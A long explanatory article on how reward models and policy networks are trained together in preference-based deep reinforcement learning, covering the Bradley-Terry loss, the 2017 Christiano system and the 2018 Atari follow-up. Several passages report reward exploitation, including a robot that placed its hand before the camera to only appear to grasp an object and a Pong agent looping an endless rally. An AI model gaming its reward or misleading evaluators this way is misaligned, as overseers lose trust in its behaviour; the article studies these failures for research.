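# How the reward model and the policy network are built and trained together in preference-based deep reinforcement learning

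## The two networks and the loop that connects them

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent from comparisons. A person watches two short examples of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. After many such choices, a learning algorithm finds a numerical reward that would explain them, and the agent trains on that reward instead of one written by a programmer. The deep version uses two neural networks. The reward model predicts a reward from behaviour, and the policy network (or policy) chooses the agent's actions.

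The method suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily specify it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled the idea up to deep networks, gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Nobody knows what formula over the robot's sensor readings would reward a well-scrambled egg, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. The approach is also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), especially when the agent is a language model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats RLHF as broader than preference-based reinforcement learning because it also includes ratings, corrections and written comments, but acknowledges that researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

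### States, returns and critics

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in some state (the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, say, or the picture on a game screen). It takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. In the ordinary setting the environment also hands back a reward, which is a single number. A whole run of states and actions is a trajectory, and a segment is a continuous stretch of one. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

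return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy takes a state and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to increase its average return. In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one.

A good action may increase the reward only many steps later, which makes it hard to tell which actions were responsible. Many algorithms therefore train another network, the critic, to estimate the return still to come, either from a state or from a state and an action together. The update makes an action more likely if it did better than the critic's estimate for that state, and less likely if it did worse. The reward model scores only the step the agent has just taken, while the critic estimates the sum of these scores over the steps ahead. Because the critic learns from the reward model's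 output, mistakes in the reward model carry over to the critic.

Algorithms also differ in which experience they can use. On-policy learning updates the policy only from behaviour that the current policy has just produced, then discards that behaviour. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is now the best-known algorithm of this type. Off-policy learning, used by soft actor-critic (SAC) for example, stores past steps in a replay buffer and keeps sampling from them long after the policy has changed. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, on-policy training tends to be more stable, while off-policy training tends to learn more from each step of experience. When the reward is learned, a replay buffer also accumulates rewards from outdated versions of the reward model, unless the system recomputes them (relabelling). On-policy algorithms avoid this problem because they discard old rewards along with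 old trajectories.

### One round of training

The basic loop has four steps.

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories.
2. The system cuts segments from those trajectories and shows them in pairs to a person, whose answers join a growing dataset of preference labels.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the labels so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, and the critic if there is one, using the reward model's output as the reward.

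The policy then acts again, slightly differently, and the next round of comparisons draws on the new behaviour. The order and timing of these steps vary. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for such methods, describes alternating phases of agent learning and reward learning, while Christiano and colleagues ran the parts as simultaneous processes. The labeller can also vary. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text, supplies the labels for a simulated robotic arm. The rest of the system alternates as usual, with SAC training the policy.

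Trajectories pass from the policy to the reward model, and reward values pass back. Ordinarily no gradient crosses in either direction. (A gradient records how a small change in each of a network's weights would change the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce.) The loss on the comparisons changes only the reward model's weights, because the clips are already recorded and the training code does not differentiate back through them into the policy that made them. The policy update treats each predicted reward as a plain number, like a game score.

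The policy's objective is kept from adjusting the reward model's weights because the quickest way to a higher return would then be to raise the predicted reward for everything the agent did. This separation also lets step 4 use almost any existing reinforcement learning algorithm. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that most researchers have used an existing algorithm, but add that this may not be the best approach.

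### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison gives a choice and no number, so fitting a reward to comparisons requires some assumption about how rewards lead to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let r(s, a) be the reward model's output for one step, and let R(A) be the sum of those outputs over all the steps of segment A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

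P(A over B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))]

The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Equal totals give a probability of one half, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare the reward scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, fairly describes training the reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method, and here a neural network computes the rewards. *UBP2* (2026), a method for getting more out of a limited number of comparisons, still uses the same probability formula, with rewards summed over steps.

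To fit the reward model, write μ = 1 if the person preferred A, μ = 0 if the person preferred B, and μ = ½ for a tie. The cross-entropy loss on one comparison is

loss = −μ log P(A over B) − (1 − μ) log P(B over A)

with natural logarithms. Training lowers the sum of this loss over the whole dataset. If the person cannot compare two clips at all, Christiano and colleagues leave the pair out.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2.0 for segment A and 1.0 for segment B. The model's probability that the person prefers A is then 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.731. If the person did prefer A, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313, and its derivative with respect to R(A) is P(A over B) − μ = 0.731 − 1 = −0.269. Because R(A) is a simple sum, the derivative is the same for every step reward in A. Gradient descent therefore pushes each step reward in A up with a strength of 0.269 and each step reward in B down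 with the same strength. The learning rate scales this push, and other steps' rewards also shift a little because all steps share the same network weights. If the person had preferred B, the loss would have been 1.313 and the push 0.731 in the opposite direction, so labels that contradict the current reward model change it most.

The push is equal for every step in the segment, so if a person prefers a clip in which a walking robot stumbles and then recovers well, the stumble gets as much credit as the recovery. Stumbles also occur in clips that people reject, where the push is downwards, so the error averages out over many comparisons. With few labels, it may not average out at all. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that credit assignment over time suffers because training fits the totals of whole segments, while the policy relies on the values of single steps. They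 instead update the policy directly with segment-level values, and report consistently better results than existing methods on simulated manipulation and locomotion tasks.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) raise the more basic objection that people may not judge a clip by the reward inside it. They imagine two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, because the scrape is penalised and the crash has not happened yet. Most viewers would presumably prefer the second.

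Knox and colleagues propose that people respond instead to regret, a measure of how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best ones available. They collected labels from human subjects in a grid-world delivery task, and the regret model predicted those labels better than the plain sum did and led to better policies. Regret is harder to use because it depends on the value of the best possible behaviour, which the algorithm has to approximate while the reward is still uncertain. That is probably one reason the plain sum remains the default. A single grid world is not much evidence about robots or games, but the car example is hard to dismiss.

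### What the labels leave open

Since only differences enter the formula, comparisons cannot fix the zero point of the reward. Add a constant c to the reward of every step. A segment of k steps gains kc, and if both segments have k steps, the gain cancels:

[R(A) + kc] − [R(B) + kc] = R(A) − R(B)

Adding c = 0.1 to the reward at each step of a 25-step segment raises the totals in the example from 2.0 and 1.0 to 4.5 and 3.5, but the probability stays at 0.731. Labels on equal-length segments therefore cannot distinguish the two reward functions, no matter how many are collected.

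If every episode has the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every trajectory's total reward and doesn't change the ranking of policies. But if the agent's behaviour can end an episode early, the constant rewards or penalises each extra step. Knox and colleagues use a small grid world in which every step has a reward of -1 until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest path. Adding 2 to each step's reward makes it +1. The best policy then avoids the goal forever, although the preference probabilities are unchanged. In their experiments on episodic grid worlds, the summed-reward model performed extremely badly without a workaround for this problem.

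They suspect that the problem partly explains why researchers so often give all tasks a fixed length. Christiano and colleagues did remove variable-length episodes, but their stated reason was that the timing of an episode's end reveals information about the task. They also rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. This step is common in reinforcement learning, and they thought it especially suitable here because the data do not determine where zero lies.

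At best, the scores are fixed up to one shared constant. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, notes the classical result that this holds only if the comparisons connect all the items. If no comparison links two groups of items, the scores in one group can shift together relative to the other without changing the loss.

Noiseless labels do not determine the scale of the reward. The labeller always picks the segment with the higher true total, so multiplying the true reward by ten leaves every label the same. Many experiments use synthetic labels of this kind, computed from a known reward. No finite scale minimises the loss, because once the reward model ranks all the pairs correctly, larger rewards always fit better. In the example, a tenfold increase cuts the loss from 0.313 to about 0.00005, and a hundredfold increase cuts it further. The final scale therefore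 depends on the learning rate, any penalty for large weights and when training stops.

Noise in the labels helps determine the sizes of the rewards. Suppose people compare A and B many times and prefer A in 73.1 per cent of trials. A reward gap of 1.0 between them then fits best, with an average loss of 0.582. Doubling the rewards makes the model predict 88 per cent, which is overconfident, and raises the average loss to 0.665. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove more generally that comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise carry information about the sizes of rewards, whereas noiseless comparisons carry information only about their order. They warn that the result depends heavily on that exact form of noise and on unlimited data, neither of which real labellers provide.

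The scale of the learned reward depends on the labeller's reliability. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues simulate labellers of varying reliability by multiplying each segment's total reward by a "rationality constant", which is 0 for random choices and infinite for perfect ones. The labels depend only on the product of the constant and the reward, so a reliable labeller with small rewards can produce the same data as an unreliable labeller with large ones.

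The right action can depend on how large the rewards are as well as on their order. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is better if the win is worth 11, but the safe action is better if the win is worth 9. In both cases, noiseless comparisons of the three outcomes rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, so these rankings can't determine which action is better.

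Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it does affect training. A basic policy update grows in proportion to the returns, so without normalisation, multiplying the rewards by ten acts much like multiplying the learning rate by ten. SAC also adds a bonus for randomness to the reward to keep the agent exploring, and the larger the rewards, the less that bonus counts. For a single choice between two actions that earn 1 and 0, with a weight of 1 on the bonus, the formula that Skalse and colleagues give for such policies puts a probability of 0.731 on the better action. With rewards of 10 and 0, the probability is 0.99995, and the agent almost stops exploring. If the predicted rewards still favour the wrong action at that point, the agent will almost always choose it.

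For the same reasons, a reward model's raw score is weak evidence of its quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing instead how often the model correctly predicts comparisons it was not trained on, whether its probabilities match the observed frequencies, and how a policy trained on it behaves.

### Why the work is split

Scoring every step by hand is impractical, so people label a small number of clips, which train a reward model to score everything else. Christiano and colleagues report that a deep reinforcement learning agent needs thousands of hours of play to get good at an Atari game. Their own Atari runs with human labellers used 5,500 comparisons, each between two clips of one to two seconds, for a total of at most about six hours of footage. Across their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience. They estimate that learning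 a separate reward model reduces the human interaction needed by about three orders of magnitude.

Earlier methods used much simpler reward functions because their problems were small. Christiano and colleagues name work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014 as their closest forerunner. That work assumed a reward that was linear in hand-coded features, and its continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom. Wilson and colleagues (2012) defined the reward as the distance from an unknown target policy, which was itself linear in hand-coded features, and tested their method on simulated labels. Neither approach transfers easily to a game screen, where nobody can list the relevant features in advance.

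Besides saving labels, separating the reward model from the policy lets engineers apply ordinary supervised learning techniques directly to the reward model and test it on its own, as Kaufmann and colleagues mention. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, are less optimistic about the testing, because people mostly learn a reward when they do not know the true one and so have nothing to check it against. People usually judge the reward model by training a policy on it and looking at the result, which is slow and noisy and relies on the same human approval that trained the reward model.

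The split also means that each network trains on something that the other keeps changing. For the policy, this is the reward. After each update of the reward model, a trajectory that used to earn a return of 4 may earn 2, and the critic's forecasts, which took many steps to learn, become inaccurate. A reward that changes in this way is called non-stationary. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy's action probabilities directly, because such methods had already worked with changing rewards elsewhere. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest, among other things, learning rates that never shrink to zero, so that the policy can keep adapting.

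The reward model's training data changes as the policy improves, because the policy produces the clips it trains on. Casper and colleagues explain that when the reward model predicts too high a reward for a behaviour, that behaviour becomes more common in the clips and people at least have a chance to mark it down, but when the predicted reward is too low, the policy stops producing the behaviour and comparisons can no longer correct the error. Collecting all the labels beforehand doesn't solve the problem, since the reward model then has to score behaviour unlike anything in its training data. The timing of new labels is also a compromise. If they come too often, the policy has not yet made full use of the old ones, and if they come too seldom, it has time to move into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

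Reward exploitation is hard to prevent because training a policy is a search for high predicted reward. Predictions are high where the behaviour is good, but also where the reward model overestimates it, and the search does not distinguish between the two. High accuracy on the existing labels offers only limited protection, because those labels cover the behaviour of earlier policies. Casper and colleagues class the difficulties of joint training as tractable, meaning that better engineering within the method could address them, but they list the exploitation of an imperfect reward as a fundamental limitation. Their example is language models, which often learn to write nonsense when trained without a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

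## The 2017 system: a policy and a reward model trained at the same time

Christiano and colleagues run the basic loop as three simultaneous processes. The agent process runs and updates the policy, and sends trajectories to the labelling process. The labelling process collects comparisons and sends the preference labels to the reward process. The reward process trains the reward model and sends the model's latest weights back to the agent process, which uses them to score its next steps.

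Clips take almost no effort to produce and labels take a lot, so the connections that carry them work differently. In *learning from human preferences*, Rahtz's independent reimplementation of the system, the agent process sends a clip only if the queue to the labelling process is empty. Otherwise it drops the clip and keeps playing. The program never drops a label, even if the labelling process has to wait before passing it on. The agent process and the reward process hold separate copies of the reward model, and the software copies each new set of weights across.

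In the Atari runs, the reward model typically trained on one label for every ten steps the agent took. Each policy update used 80 steps, five from each of 16 parallel copies of the game, so the reward model trained on about eight labels between policy updates. As a result, the reward changed slightly all the time instead of in large jumps. Christiano and colleagues did not compare this with a system that trains the networks in turn, so their results can't show whether training both at once is itself an advantage.

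### The networks and their training algorithms

The robot tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Their reward model is small, with two layers of 64 units each and a single output. Each unit applies a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive values as they are and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. Christiano and colleagues point out that the true rewards in these tasks are simple polynomials, so a simpler reward model would have been enough. They kept the neural network because it also works for goals that nobody has a formula for.

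The 2017 system used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) to train the robot policies. TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy's action probabilities from their previous values.

In the Atari games, both networks receive images of 84 by 84 pixels, stacked four at a time so that movement is visible. The reward model passes them through four convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image and record where each filter matches. Each layer has 16 filters, which are 7, 5, 3 and 3 pixels wide in successive layers and move 3, 2, 1 and 1 pixels at a time. A layer of 64 units and a single output follow. The model has about 65,000 weights if the layers add no padding at the edges, which is small for a network that processes images. Its input includes only the images, not the action. Because the games display their own score, Christiano and colleagues painted over that part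 of the screen. They also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game.

The Atari policy uses a network design that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, with three convolutional layers and a layer of 512 units. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains the policy by running several copies of the game at once and updating both the policy and the critic every few steps.

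| | Simulated robots | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | two layers of 64 units, one output | four convolutional layers of 16 filters, a layer of 64 units, one output |
| Policy algorithm | TRPO | A2C |
| Discount factor γ | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Weight of the entropy bonus | 0.01 (0.001 for the swimmer) | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation of the predicted reward | 1 | 0.05 |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps) | 1.7 seconds (25 steps) |
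| Labels on untrained behaviour | 25 per cent of the total | 500 |
| Label rate after T frames | 2 million / (T + 2 million) | roughly proportional to 5 million / (T + 5 million) |

The 2017 system used TRPO and A2C, which are both on-policy algorithms. Lee and colleagues describe this as a way to reduce the effects of a changing reward, and they rebuilt the method with PPO, which is also on-policy. The policy and the critic still have to adapt as the reward changes. A2C's learning rate started at 0.0007 and was scheduled to reach zero after 80 million steps, but the runs stopped at 50 million, when it was still about 0.00026. The agent could therefore keep learning until the end, although these were standard settings chosen for ordinary rewards.

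Christiano and colleagues adjusted only one policy setting, TRPO's entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. With two actions, an even split has an entropy of 0.693 and a 99-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.056. The algorithm multiplies the entropy by a small weight and adds the result to the objective, so a policy that keeps trying different actions scores slightly higher.

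TRPO normally relies on small policy updates to keep the policy exploring for long enough. This is reasonable when the reward is fixed, because the policy has usually gathered evidence for a few actions by the time it settles on them. If the reward then changes, that evidence is out of date, but the policy rarely tries other actions.

### Three reward models and one reward

The system trains an ensemble of three reward models with the same architecture and uses their average as the reward. Each model trains on its own sample of n labels, drawn at random with replacement from a dataset of n, so some labels appear several times and about 37 per cent (1/e) do not appear at all. Christiano and colleagues set aside the same share of the data for each model to test how well it predicts labels it has not trained on.

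The 2017 system normalises the reward models' outputs separately before averaging them. If one model's rewards ranged from −10 to 10 and another's from −1 to 1, a plain average would mostly reflect the first, even though both might predict people's choices about equally well.

Normalisation also stops some changes in the reward model from disturbing the policy. If the reward's zero point drifts by c, the return from every state in a never-ending task changes by c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a drift of 0.05 shifts all the critic's target values by 5, although no behaviour has become better or worse. Setting the mean to zero removes this drift, and fixing the standard deviation keeps the scale steady.

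The predicted rewards have a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Christiano and colleagues say that they could have changed the learning rate and the entropy bonus instead, but the small value let them keep the settings that work with real game scores. A2C normally clips those scores to between −1 and 1, and the score on most steps is 0. A reward of 1 on one step in 400, and 0 on the others, has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so that value is plausible. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues also used 0.05 in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They found the value by experiment and describe it as important for stable training.

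Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Rahtz describes a couple of months of failed runs, which he eventually traced to the normalisation of rewards and pixel values. The reward model had been predicting preferences accurately throughout, because accuracy depends only on which clip gets the higher total reward, whereas the policy trains on the reward values themselves.

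### Why no episode ends early

Setting the average reward to zero is safe only if the agent can't change the length of an episode. Many of the standard tasks do end early, for instance when a robot falls over or a player dies. Christiano and colleagues removed these endings because they reveal information about the task. In the robot tasks, they replaced them with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from the labels. The Atari games still restarted after a death, but the agent received no signal of this, so it experienced the games as one continuous episode. The synthetic labels counted the end of a game as a penalty in every game except Pong.

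The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of algorithms for learning rewards and copying behaviour, gives two examples of how the end of an episode can reveal information about the task. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the episode ends when the pole falls, so any constant positive reward teaches the agent to balance. In MountainCar, the episode ends when the car reaches the top of a hill, so a constant negative reward teaches the agent to get there. The agent can learn either task from a reward model that gets only the sign of the reward right, which is a single bit of information. The library therefore disallows preference-based training on tasks with variable-length episodes by default.

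Comparisons of equal-length clips leave a constant offset in the reward undetermined, so they don't determine whether a step's reward is positive or negative. Normalisation would set that offset without regard to the task. It would make the reward for every below-average step negative, so an agent that expected mostly such steps would do best to end the episode as soon as possible.

### Few labels, used many times

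The reward model trains on one label for every ten steps, or about 5 million labels over an Atari run of 50 million steps. Only 5,500 of these labels are different, so each is used around 900 times on average. The reward model could easily memorise them, and it may then give meaningless rewards everywhere outside the labelled clips.

One safeguard is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. Christiano and colleagues adjust its strength during training to keep the loss on held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training labels. A higher ratio suggests that the model is memorising the training labels and needs a stronger penalty. A ratio close to 1 suggests that the penalty is so strong that the model is learning too little from the labels.

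The Atari reward model also uses batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside the network in a steady range, and dropout, which switches off a random half of a layer's units at each training step so that the prediction can't depend on a few of them. Rahtz found training surprisingly sensitive to how he applied dropout. His program had switched off different units for the two clips in a pair, so it scored them with slightly different networks. When he corrected this, the policy stopped learning, although the reward model's accuracy looked exactly the same as before.

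Another safeguard concerns wrong answers. According to the Bradley-Terry model, people almost never choose the worse clip if the difference in reward is large. Real labellers make a slip now and then, however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that one answer in ten is a coin toss. If P is the probability from the Bradley-Terry formula, the corrected probability is

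P′ = 0.9P + 0.05

The probability of 0.731 in the earlier example becomes 0.708. That is a small change, but P′ can never rise above 0.95 or fall below 0.05, and this matters when a label contradicts a confident prediction. If P is the plain probability of the answer that the person actually gave, the strength of the push on each step reward changes from 1 − P to

0.9P(1 − P) / (0.9P + 0.05)

Suppose the reward model scores clip A 5 points higher than clip B, and the labeller presses the key for B by mistake. The plain formula gives a push of 0.993, close to the maximum of 1. The correction reduces this to 0.107. But it also makes the reward model learn slowly from a surprising label that is correct.

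Rahtz left the correction out because he could not see how to implement it in a way that would affect the gradients. The formula shows that it does affect them if the program applies it before taking the logarithm in the loss. Wrong labels can do damage. When Lee and colleagues tested two preference-based methods, including their version of the 2017 system, with a simulated teacher that gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, both methods often performed poorly. As they describe it, their reward model used the plain formula, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the correction would have helped. Their teacher was also wrong twice as often as the correction assumes, because the correction treats 10 per cent of answers as coin tosses, half of which are right.

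### When people label and which clips they see

Training begins with clips from an untrained policy, which acts essentially at random. In the Atari runs, the reward model then makes 200 passes over the first 500 labels before the policy starts to learn. Christiano and colleagues did this to keep the policy from learning bad behaviour from an untrained reward model and never recovering. For example, a policy trained on a meaningless early reward might settle on standing still, and nearly all the clips after that would look the same.

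New labels arrive quickly at first, then more slowly as training continues. For Atari, the rate after T frames is roughly proportional to 5 million / (T + 5 million), and the program lowers it in steps every 5 million frames. After 20 million frames, labels arrive at 5 / (20 + 5) = 0.2, or a fifth, of the initial rate. The early labels give the policy a usable reward from the start, and later ones correct the reward model as the policy reaches new situations. Contractors worked at uneven speeds, so the runs with human labels followed this schedule only approximately.

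The Atari reward model trains on only the latest 3,000 labels. Otherwise, the accumulating old comparisons would outweigh the new ones, which show the policy's current behaviour. In a run with 5,500 labels, the first 2,500 have been dropped by the end, including all the comparisons of random play. The reward model could in principle lose its ability to score early behaviour correctly, though Christiano and colleagues do not report that it did.

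The program draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs from the agent's latest behaviour. Each of the three reward models predicts how likely a person is to prefer clip A, and the program shows the person the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.107, so the program would choose that pair over one with predictions of 0.55, 0.5 and 0.45, whose variance is 0.002. If all three models predict 0.5, the variance is zero even though the person's answer is uncertain, because the models all rate the clips as about equally good.

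There is little evidence that choosing clips by the reward models' disagreement helps. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation and report that it made performance worse on some tasks. In Rahtz's early experiments, training seemed more likely to succeed with randomly chosen clips, so he used a single reward model and random selection. Ibarz and colleagues also found no improvement over random selection, and computing the disagreement slowed down the training of their reward model. Rahtz wonders whether the method concentrates on strange clips and neglects common situations. Three models may also be too few to measure uncertainty well. Random selection looks like the better default for a system of this kind.

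Most of the people who labelled the clips were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a short description of the task, and for Atari they first had to play the game for five minutes. The instructions for the robot tasks included the sentence "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip," and the Atari instructions told labellers to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Both instructions ask people to judge a clip by what happens in it, as the summed-reward formula assumes. Labellers may not have followed these instructions, but the instructions make the objection of Knox and colleagues, that people judge the quality of the agent's decisions, somewhat less of a concern for this dataset.

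### Results on known tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the system on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. All of these have a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure its performance and produce synthetic labels. For comparison, they trained agents directly on the true reward.

On the robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning, but training was less stable and results varied more between runs. The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so 700 comparisons took about 35 minutes to an hour. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as useful as synthetic labels to equally useful, except on Ant, a four-legged robot. Human labels did clearly better there, apparently because the contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

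The results with synthetic labels average five runs per task, but those with human labels come from only one run per task, and on two tasks an author of the paper did the labelling. Since training with a learned reward varied more from run to run, small differences between the results with human and synthetic labels don't mean much. Rahtz saw large variation on his simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, where settings that had worked before succeeded in only one of three further runs.

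With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better on the robot tasks than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be better shaped, because the reward model rewards behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward, which gives the agent useful feedback sooner. Rahtz saw something similar in Pong, where the predicted reward seemed to rise a little whenever the agent hit the ball, although the labels reflected only points won and lost. The conference version of the paper adds two other possible explanations, subtle changes in the relative size of rewards and the use of the entropy bonus, but none of the experiments distinguishes between the three.

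The Atari games were harder. Each result with synthetic labels is an average of three runs, and the human result is again a single run, with 5,500 labels. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. In Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on synthetic labels eventually came close but took longer. In SpaceInvaders and Breakout, they improved a great deal but never reached that level.

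Agents trained on human labels usually performed as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as agents trained on 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues mention labelling errors, disagreement between contractors and uneven working speeds as possible causes. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) put it more strongly in *Learning through human feedback*, writing that the system failed to work at all in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout.

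In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on people's labels beat the one trained on the true score. The player scores by overtaking other cars, and an agent that acts at random rarely manages it, so A2C learns little from the true score. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

### Goals without a score

Christiano and colleagues also trained Hopper, a one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. It worked, but they thought the resulting backflip was much less elegant than the one trained from comparisons.

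With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot learned to run on one leg. With about 1,300, an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it. The researchers provided the labels themselves and judged the results by watching them, and no score exists that could confirm their judgement.

Labellers can also make mistakes that no reward model can correct. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reward model had learned correctly from the labels, but the labellers had mistaken the appearance of a grasp for a real one. The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge, which solved the problem.

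Labels were already fairly cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimate that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. They conclude that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

### Removing parts of the system

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time and retraining with synthetic labels. They used 700 labels and five runs per robot task, and 5,500 labels and three runs per Atari game, with a few small exceptions. The test without an ensemble also switched to random clips, since disagreement can't be measured with a single model. Comparing it with the test that kept the ensemble but chose clips at random isolates the effect of averaging.

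Comparing clips worked much better than comparing single frames, which would have taken considerably more comparisons to get the same results on the robot tasks. Longer clips helped more per comparison but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand what they were looking at, and beyond that their time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the shortest clip length at which time grew this way.

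Christiano and colleagues also tried training the reward model to predict the true total reward of each clip instead of learning from comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though one would expect exact scores to be more useful. They think exact prediction is difficult because the rewards vary widely in size. In Atari, they clipped the rewards, so the model predicted little more than their sign, and neither method was consistently better.

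Rahtz's program is a rougher test of several parts at once. It had no ensemble, L2 regularisation, correction for labelling errors or declining label rate, but it still learned Pong from synthetic labels and learned to drive alongside other cars in Enduro from human labels. So none of these parts is necessary on easy tasks. They may still make failures less common, but two successful games are too few to tell.

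The most damaging change was to collect all the labels at the start. The reward model then learned only part of the true reward, and policies that maximised it sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally forever. An untrained player loses almost every point, so early clips probably contain many missed balls and very few winning shots. A reward model can learn from these clips that missing the ball is bad, but not much about winning. If it also gives a small reward for each hit, as Rahtz's seemed to, an endless rally may earn the most predicted reward.

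Leike and colleagues attribute the failure to overestimated rewards in situations nobody had labelled. If people were still labelling clips, they would see the endless rally in the next batch and could prefer a clip where the agent wins the point.

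## Atari in 2018: alternating updates, and the effect of freezing the reward model

Ibarz and colleagues kept the design of the 2017 Atari reward model, but they trained it and the agent's network in turn, replaced A2C with an off-policy algorithm, and had the agent start by copying recorded human play. In a side experiment, they froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. In three of the nine games, the new agent did far worse than the original.

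The recordings make up for two weaknesses of learning from comparisons alone. An agent that explores at random rarely gets far in a hard game, so its clips give people little to choose between. Comparisons also yield only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human time.

### Taking turns

An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each game. Training then begins with four preparatory steps.

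1. The policy trains on the recordings for 20,000 batches and learns to copy the expert's actions.
2. The policy plays the game, and the annotator labels 500 pairs of clips from the result.
3. The reward model trains on these labels for 50,000 batches of 16 pairs.
4. The policy trains on the recordings for another 60,000 batches.

The policy trains on the recordings twice because part of its loss depends on rewards, and in step 1 the untrained reward model gives only small random values.

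The main loop has 500 rounds. In each round, the agent plays for 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed. The system then picks random pairs of clips from that round, collects labels for them, and trains the reward model on 6,250 batches of 16 pairs. The system updates the policy every four steps, so the reward stays the same for 25,000 policy updates and then changes all at once. In the 2017 system, the reward changed slightly between consecutive policy updates.

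As in 2017, new labels arrived more slowly as training went on. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, which works out at about 50 after the first round and about five after the last. Most experiments used synthetic labels, which the program added immediately. Human contractors labelled clips about every six hours, or every 12 rounds, so the policy took 1.2 million steps between sets of human labels.

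### Hundreds of passes over the same labels

Each round of reward training uses 6,250 × 16 = 100,000 pairs, or one for every step the agent has just taken. The 2017 system used one for every ten steps. Training on 100,000 pairs amounts to 200 passes over the whole set when there are 500 labels, and about 15 when there are 6,800.

The real numbers are higher because the system holds back 1/e of the labels for testing. That leaves about 316 of the first 500 labels for training, with about 316 passes over them per round. By the end of the run, this falls to about 23 passes per round over 4,300 labels. The initial fit in step 3 takes around 2,500 passes.

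This much repetition increases the risk that the reward model memorises its labels, and the agent trains on any faulty rewards for a whole round. The risk was greater with human labels, because the reward model trained for about 12 rounds before new labels arrived.

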